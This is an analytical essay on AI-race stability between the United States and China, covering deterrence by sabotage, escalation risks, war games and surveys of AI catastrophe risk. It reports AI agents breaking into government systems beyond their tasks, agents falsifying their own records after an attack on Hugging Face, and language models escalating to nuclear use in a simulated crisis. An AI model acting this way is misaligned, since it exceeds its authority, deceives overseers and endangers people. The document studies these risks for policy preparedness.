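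Fear of nuclear retaliation might also deter a state from attempting sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI industry, and Wildeford and Delaney say it isn't obvious that this would be riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

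Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM as if it were retaliation. They argue that the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike and hit back, and that the threat works even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This deals with some of the differences that Wildeford and Delaney list between MAIM and nuclear deterrence, but not with the worry that the victim would retaliate. The methods a state could use without much fear of retaliation, such as anonymous sabotage, are the ones most likely to cause only a short delay, while those that would cause a long delay, such as missile strikes, could start a war. This seems to be the most serious problem for MAIM, and none of the replies solves it.

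### How much could rivals see?

A state can't sabotage a dangerous project at the right moment if it doesn't know how far the project has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives several reasons why states might misjudge this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model design and efficient use of data, which don't show up in satellite images. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Research is also spread across many laboratories, and governments might release false information to look less advanced than they are. China can probably monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American laboratories are less secure.

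Arnold distinguishes two errors. American analysts could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it is about to build superintelligence, or they could miss a real breakthrough. Even a competent agency will often make the first error when real bids for superintelligence are rare. Suppose it reviews 100 large projects over several years, of which five are real bids. It recognises 90% of the five and mistakenly raises the alarm about 10% of the other 95. It will raise about 14 alarms, and more than nine of them will be false. If it acts only on stronger evidence, it will make fewer false accusations but miss more real bids.

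Each government's fear could also increase the other's. If each thinks the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Their motive then changes from preventive to pre-emptive, and they have less time to check the evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least encourage governments to accept inspections. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, since a frightened government might attack on bad evidence even without such a policy. But it doesn't show that MAIM would work. Deterrence requires the threatened state to believe that it will be attacked if it cheats and left alone if it doesn't, and bad intelligence weakens both beliefs. A government gains little by sticking to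 harmless projects if those are likely to be attacked too.

MIRI adds that the argument about inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Ordinary spying could justify a first demand for access, so the argument isn't entirely circular. But the intelligence would have to be good, and a government with something to hide would call it a pretext.

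The time available also depends on how fast AI improves. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes only days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections AI would need months or years of automated research to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to act. That may be so, but spies, analysts and politicians would need much of that time. Even OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents as the likely culprits. A foreign intelligence service would know less than the company did, and would also have to convince a head of government.

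### Where would the line be?

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, as well as MIRI, describe what strategists call salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war.

Abecassis finds problems with the obvious places to draw a red line. Fully automated AI research is the last stage before an intelligence explosion, so a ban on it would come very late. An earlier line, at models that could do such research, would also cover ordinary products, because a model good at programming is also likely to be good at improving AI. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a new model will be. They can also make it considerably more capable after its main training, with better tools and further tuning, so a model that tested below the line could cross it later.

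Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line. Disruption would be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation of AI without human help. They also argue that precise lines aren't necessary. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still affect how people behave. States could clarify what they meant in regular talks, and if these failed, a first act of sabotage would show that a rival had crossed the line.

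The general point about vagueness is correct. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, even if nobody had said exactly how many cities had to lose power for it to count. Automating research produces no such obvious event. If the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision rises from 26% to 50%, 80% and then 95%, China would have to decide which figure justifies an attack, using a number that the company calculates itself.

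The idea that sabotage can send a message also conflicts with the claim that it needn't be traceable. Training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, so engineers who don't know they were attacked will fix the fault and carry on, and their government will get no warning. For sabotage to communicate anything, the victim has to know who did it and why, which again exposes the saboteur to retaliation.

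MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see a chip factory, and nobody can train a frontier model without the chips. An early line would also leave time to respond if a state crossed it. But the world would have to give up or delay many useful applications of AI, as Abecassis acknowledges. Both countries crossed any such line long ago, so they would have to agree to go back behind it.

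### When nobody backs down

MAIM depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously enough to risk a conflict over it, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they do. Governments today treat training a large model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Those attitudes would have to nearly reverse for MAIM to work. A government would also need to be very confident that its rival was about to dominate it, and that confidence would be hard to reach when the rival is only a few months ahead. If a rival made threats, American politicians might find it hard to negotiate without looking weak.

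Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spies and cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, since such preparation is already part of their job. They add that norms can change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of MAIM as coercive. In their view, a state that sabotages a rival seeking total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor.

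The point about spies is convincing for the lowest steps. Both countries are probably already looking for ways into each other's data centres, but that doesn't mean a president would approve a missile strike. Norms did change after 1930, but only once two atomic bombs had shown everyone what the weapons could do. Nothing comparable has happened with superintelligence, and by the time something does, it may be too late for sabotage. The argument about self-defence has the same weakness, since the other side would have to be persuaded that its research was an attack.

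Abecassis reports that in exercises where players act out an AI race, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other in secret and both continue more slowly, though he warns that the sample is small. This is neither the peace that MAIM is meant to bring nor the war that its critics fear. The delay could help everyone if the two sides used it for safety research. If they used it to build defences and retaliate, they would reach superintelligence somewhat later, with more secrecy and less trust between them.

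Delaney has tried to estimate MAIM's chances of working. He gives a 70% probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI effectively enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and he says they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. But they help to show where people disagree. Someone who accepts the other two figures but sees only a 20% chance of an effective Chinese attack would get about 8%.

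### Surviving instead of threatening

Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed an alternative with Frelinger, called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then deciding how to respond, instead of launching missiles as soon as a warning comes in. AGI Rideout applies lessons from the measures that stabilised the Cold War, and relies on a resilient AI industry and on countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons. A rival would have less to gain by attacking an industry that was hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller accept that nobody knows how AGI will arrive, so they aim to avoid disaster on any path and keep future leaders' options open.

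Mazarr, another of those critics, makes a similar but more detailed proposal. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Above all, it would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, build spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society for attacks, with better cybersecurity and plans for running essential services when computers fail.

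In the earlier example of a limited strike, spare capacity that cut the attacker's chances of success from 50% to 20% would make the strike a bad idea. No one would need to make threats, agree on a red line or know exactly what a rival was doing. In these respects, resilience is less demanding for governments than MAIM.

Mazarr's argument depends on a different assumption, that AI will advance gradually. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery becomes a usable weapon. No country would then suddenly gain control over the rest. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI that causes harm without anyone telling it to. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could instead quickly put one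 country far ahead of the others. If they are right, China would have most reason to fear a well-protected American project. They warn that a secretive, heavily defended race would invite panic.

Neither plan deals fully with loss of control. MAIM at least gives rivals a reason and a means to interrupt a reckless project. The Rideout strategy isn't meant to slow anyone down, and some of its measures could make an accident worse. Data centres that are hidden, scattered and built to keep running under attack would be harder to shut down, both for a foreign enemy and for a government that had lost control of the AI inside them.

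## How could a crisis escalate to war, and what do war games show?

A war could begin without any government deciding to attack a rival's AI project. Officials might blame the wrong country for a cyberattack, mistake spying for preparation to strike, or act on a false intelligence report. Such mistakes are more dangerous when leaders think they have no time to check the facts, and AI can cause these mistakes as well as reduce the time for catching them. A conflict over Taiwan and its chip factories could also pull in the United States and China.

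A crisis could escalate in these ways without superintelligence, but belief in a race would increase the risk, because a government that expects sabotage is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report, written with a chatbot's help, had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. The American command for the region did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

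Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes what happened. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which the officials who received it treated like any other. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

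According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, all four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Only one source said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN also could not find out which chatbot the analyst had used.

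The chatbot made the original error, but apparently nobody checked its conclusion against the evidence before the report went out, which was the more serious failure. The second use of AI then made the error harder to notice. Officials tend to trust a report in the standard format because they assume that trained people have weighed its contents.

A late review by people who could still stop the operation was the safeguard that worked. It is unclear whether the rules required this review or someone happened to be suspicious. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information, and one source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

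In this case, a chatbot gave a wrong answer and people relied on it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model was under direct human supervision, and he complains that the technology industry is too absorbed in imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger. He is right that this was not a loss of control, but the incident doesn't make one any less likely, since an army can misuse a chatbot in the same year that a laboratory loses control of its agents.

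Promises to keep humans in charge would not have prevented the incident either, because humans made every decision about the ship. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) treats that agreement as a foundation for further talks. A more useful rule would require analysts to label any conclusion that came from AI, and someone else to check it against the original evidence before forces move.

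Boarding the ship might not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise and China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had identified the wrong building. The bombs killed three Chinese citizens, but the two countries did not go to war.

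These cases show that serious intelligence errors can happen without AI, and that Beijing has tolerated some very damaging ones. The 2026 operation could have been harder to contain than the *Yinhe* affair, because American troops would have boarded by force in the middle of a war, and China's navy is now far stronger. If a fight on deck had killed Chinese sailors, Chinese leaders would have faced strong pressure to respond.

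China could make a similar mistake. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of public requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024, and found that the military too wants AI for intelligence, command and targeting.

### Rogue agent or hostile government?

When an AI agent breaks into a government's computers, the government has to work out whether anyone sent it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, a portal of the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The news broke in September, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the commentator Cory Alpert argues that the Australian case was the first to raise the prospect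 of AI taking hostile actions without a political decision.

The United States and its ally Australia could ask OpenAI what had happened and have some confidence in the answer. If a Chinese agency had found the same agent in its own network, it would have seen a skilled intruder using an American model and perhaps American computers. It would have seen the same thing if American intelligence had sent the agent. Identifying the model would not identify the operator, since a government can use a commercial model too. Erratic behaviour or a pointless target might suggest an accident, but a spy agency could fake both.

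The best evidence would be the developer's records of the task it gave the agent and when the agent went beyond that task. China would have to get these records from a company in the country it suspected. They might also be unreliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of theirs.

How much this evidence helps depends on what the victim believed beforehand. Suppose Chinese investigators are initially 90% sure that American intelligence is responsible, or odds of nine to one. They then find erratic behaviour that is five times as likely from a runaway agent as from a spy agency. The odds fall to nine to five, so they should still be 64% sure that the intrusion was deliberate. If they also received company records whose contents were ten times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack, the figure would fall to about 15%. Investigators who thought the records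 were easy to forge would barely lower their estimate.

A state whose hackers are caught can also blame a rogue AI agent. The more often states do this, the less anyone will believe a company that reports a real accident.

Governments have suspected the wrong culprit before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. The mistake did little harm because the intrusions had not killed anyone and officials could wait for the investigation.

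### An exercise about an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested what American officials might do if they could not wait. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

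In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The participants' plans depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

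A wrong guess would therefore be harmful either way. If a government mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, it would threaten the country whose help it most needed while the agents kept spreading. If it mistook a Chinese attack for an accident, it might share details of its defences with China. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them act more aggressively.

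They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These would give investigators time without threatening anyone. But participants doubted that the government could shut down so many privately owned machines selectively, or at all.

The exercise had no Chinese team, so it can't show how Beijing would have reacted to American forces moving towards Taiwan. The designers also chose a scenario about loss of control. The result about blame is still convincing because it follows from the options themselves and would hold for almost any group of players.

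In another RAND scenario, China stirred up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026. Protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart. For example, a data centre fire set by American protesters could look like the start of a Chinese campaign. Players therefore struggled to identify who was behind the attacks in time to respond usefully.

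### When spying looks like preparation for war

A state that correctly identifies who hacked it may still not know why. A hacker who can copy a power company's files can often also shut down its equipment. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), Ben Buchanan wrote that states break into each other's networks partly for defensive reasons, such as learning about planned attacks, but the victim cannot be sure that the intruder isn't preparing an attack. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a future crisis.

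The danger is greatest if the intrusion reaches a nuclear command system. Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a hacker looking for information about ships might appear to be disabling a country's ability to retaliate.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and two co-authors, used a war game with 580 players to examine this fear. The researchers varied whether teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams showed no immediate tendency to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did lead some of them to let lower-ranking officers or machines launch weapons. The greater danger came from teams' confidence in their own cyber weapons, which encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

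This is somewhat reassuring about leaders who merely fear an intrusion, but less so about a state with a large lead in AI, which might have many such cyber weapons and too much faith in them.

AI could also leave people less time to discover a mistake. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no similar institution can halt a clash between two navies.

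Flash wars would require governments to let machines fire without human permission, which they can refuse to do. But even if they refuse, an officer who has two minutes to review each of a computer's recommendations, and no independent evidence to check them against, may approve nearly all of them.

In November 1979, a training scenario made American warning computers show a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood down. The check worked because the sensors were separate from the faulty computer. If one AI system combined all the sensor data and wrote the summary, officers might have no independent source to check the summary against.

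### Taiwan and its chip factories

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, with or without AI. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it weapons and deliberately does not say whether it would fight. AI makes a conflict there more consequential because Taiwanese factories, mostly owned by the company TSMC, make most of the world's advanced chips, including those in nearly all leading American AI systems. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but not enough to replace its Taiwanese output.

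China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and experienced engineers, and the fighting could easily wreck them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch manufacturer ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely if China invaded.

A Chinese government that feared losing the AI race might care more about denying the chips to the United States. American export controls already limit how many of them China can buy, so China would lose fewer than the United States would. A blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American soil. It would also badly hurt China's economy, and AI developers could keep using the chips they already had. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the AI race, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations between the players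 less stable.

The factories can also be a reason for restraint. Some Taiwanese call them a "silicon shield", because the United States would want to protect them and China would not want to lose them. The shield weakens if both countries learn to make enough chips at home, as both are trying to do.

A Taiwan crisis would make any mistake more dangerous. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which China moves against Taiwan and tries to delay American reinforcements with cyberattacks on transport. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways. The other five involved the AI that increasingly helps run them, with attacks such as false sensor readings and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI reads).

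If a runaway agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese port's computers during such a crisis, Chinese commanders would be expecting American cyberattacks on such targets. They might have to decide whether to respond while the company was still investigating. OpenAI needed a week to identify the culprit after the Hugging Face attack, and a similar delay in a crisis could be far too long.

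The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has also gamed the war itself, playing out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 study. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of personnel. For a 2024 study with researchers at MIT, CSIS added nuclear weapons and ran the game 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese players feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to prevent nuclear use. A war that began over chips could therefore become nuclear for reasons unrelated to AI.

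### Games about the race itself

Few war games have examined whether states would fight to stop a rival's AI project. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game RAND designed for this purpose. In it, the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI and can use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. The researchers want to learn when players take such steps, how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more stable. RAND calls its findings from early plays "initial observations and hypotheses", so Breakwater cannot yet show how likely an attack is.

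The game *Intelligence Rising* typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A 2024 paper by the game's developers drew on 43 games over four years. In these games, companies generally raced each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the developers had grown more concerned about this over time.

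The paper shows that players can reach a preventive war without a designer scripting it. But it relies on the impressions of the people who ran the games, who may remember a dramatic war better than a dull negotiation. The games also took place before the American and Chinese governments began their current talks on AI, so players may have had less reason to think cooperation was realistic.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

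Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a war game with language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew this had happened.

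At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game, and both did in 95% of them. The models also used nuclear weapons often:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% is one game and 14% is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme both times and the accident rule raised it to all-out war, although some of the footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

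No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models de-escalated only by being less aggressive, and the mildest option any of them chose was a return to the starting position. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was cautious, lost every time and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games. With a deadline it used these weapons in every game and won three-quarters of the time. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched multiple nuclear strikes just before time ran out, while its opponent's strategy still relied on that restraint.

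A government that believed a rival would have superintelligence in a month would face a similar deadline, so the pattern fits the worry about preventive attack. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The models are also out of date, and newer ones might play differently.

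The study is better evidence about AI advisers than about leaders. A language model has no family to lose in a nuclear strike, and these models were playing a game that one side had to win. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the human players, who included senior officials and other experts, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A president who asked such a model for options might therefore get a more warlike list than a human staff would write. The president would still have to choose from it, and the ship incident suggests that busy officials may not ask where the list came from.

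### What games can say about real leaders

Games with human players have some of the same weaknesses. Players face no real consequences for bold choices, and they may find choosing war more interesting than waiting for more intelligence. Those who already work on AI risk may be more inclined than a real cabinet to believe that a rival is close to superintelligence. Most of the published American games have had few or no players with experience in China's government, so they show how Americans imagine Chinese decisions.

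A few runs also can't establish how often groups would choose war. If none of four groups chose war, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as about 50%, because at that rate all four would avoid war about 6% of the time. Even hundreds of runs would only measure how such people behave in that game.

Girven writes that RAND's team ran nine crisis scenarios 52 times in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, and that the aim was "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises have been useful for preparedness. Participants in the Robot Insurgency runs discovered that they had no quick way to tell an accident from an attack and no plan for shutting down infected machines. A government can fix both problems without knowing how likely the scenario is.

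Games can also expose a bad assumption before leaders act on it. In September 1964 senior American officials took part in Sigma II-64, a Pentagon game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to break the North's will and drew the United States further into the war. The Johnson administration still began a sustained bombing campaign the following March.

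## How likely are these catastrophes?

War games can't measure how likely a catastrophe is, and there are no past cases to count. Most published probabilities are guesses by well-informed people, so they depend on who is guessing and on the exact question. The best-known figures are about human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power, so they are of little use for estimating the chance of war.

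### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The question had no deadline, and it included outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose their power.

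AI Impacts asked other participants a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice that for the broader question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

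The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and reported the results in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which says they came out in September 2026, the median for the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The doubling of the median looks more dramatic than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Researchers also disagree enormously. A quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

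Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Of those who answered a version of the extinction question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. If none of the people who didn't reply would have given such a high answer, the share of all those contacted would be about 5%. That is an extreme assumption. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its method look weaker than it is. For the 2023 edition, the organisers offered payment and said little in the invitation about the survey's content, so that people without strong views would take part. The 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

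Other groups give very different answers. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median, but it is not independent evidence, because the models were trained on what people have written.

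### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for 80 experts on global dangers and 89 superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. After months of exchanging arguments, they gave these median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
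| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people within five years | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

FRI's tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a figure of nearly 3% from the tournament, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of that.

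Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2100. They have also underestimated AI. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is only one question, but it suggests that the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger may partly reflect low expectations of the technology.

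For a later study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), FRI brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much after long discussion. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

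The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come. Timing matters in a race between states because a later danger leaves more time for treaties and safety research.

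### Figures from people at the laboratories

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate correctly, but the summary above it changes the period to "this decade", which would leave only three or four years.

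*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, and 70% over three years about 33%.

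Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

People at the laboratories may have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to listen to them, but those who publish estimates are not typical. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former laboratory employees, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that it interviewed disproportionately many people from safety teams. Many people join such teams because they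 are already worried.

### War, loss of control and extinction

A great-power war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing human extinction or putting AI in charge. Humans could also permanently lose control of AI and survive, like the gorillas in Bostrom's comparison. Paul Christiano's warning in September was about irreversible loss of control, and Hubinger's was about everyone dying, so their statements are not two estimates of the same outcome.

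Extinction is harder to bring about than either a war or a loss of control. In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined three ways AI might cause it. They concluded that even a nuclear war using all the world's warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely scattered. An engineered disease could kill nearly everyone, but AI might then have to hunt down isolated groups of survivors to cause extinction. AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by producing huge amounts of very strong greenhouse gases.

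One study could not rule out extinction, but it concluded that an AI would have to intend to kill everyone, control important physical systems, deceive people about what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance, all at the same time. It also concluded that people would probably have time to notice and respond. These findings make extinction seem less likely as a by-product of an ordinary war or accident. They are much less informative about an AI that can invent new methods, and the study gives no overall probability.

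The FRI figures show a similar difference. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were over 50 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, but for AI the ratio was less than six. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was less likely than a nuclear one, but more likely to cause extinction if it happened.

Some surveys use a much broader definition of catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The study is useful for comparing risks with one another, but its probabilities are not comparable to estimates of extinction.

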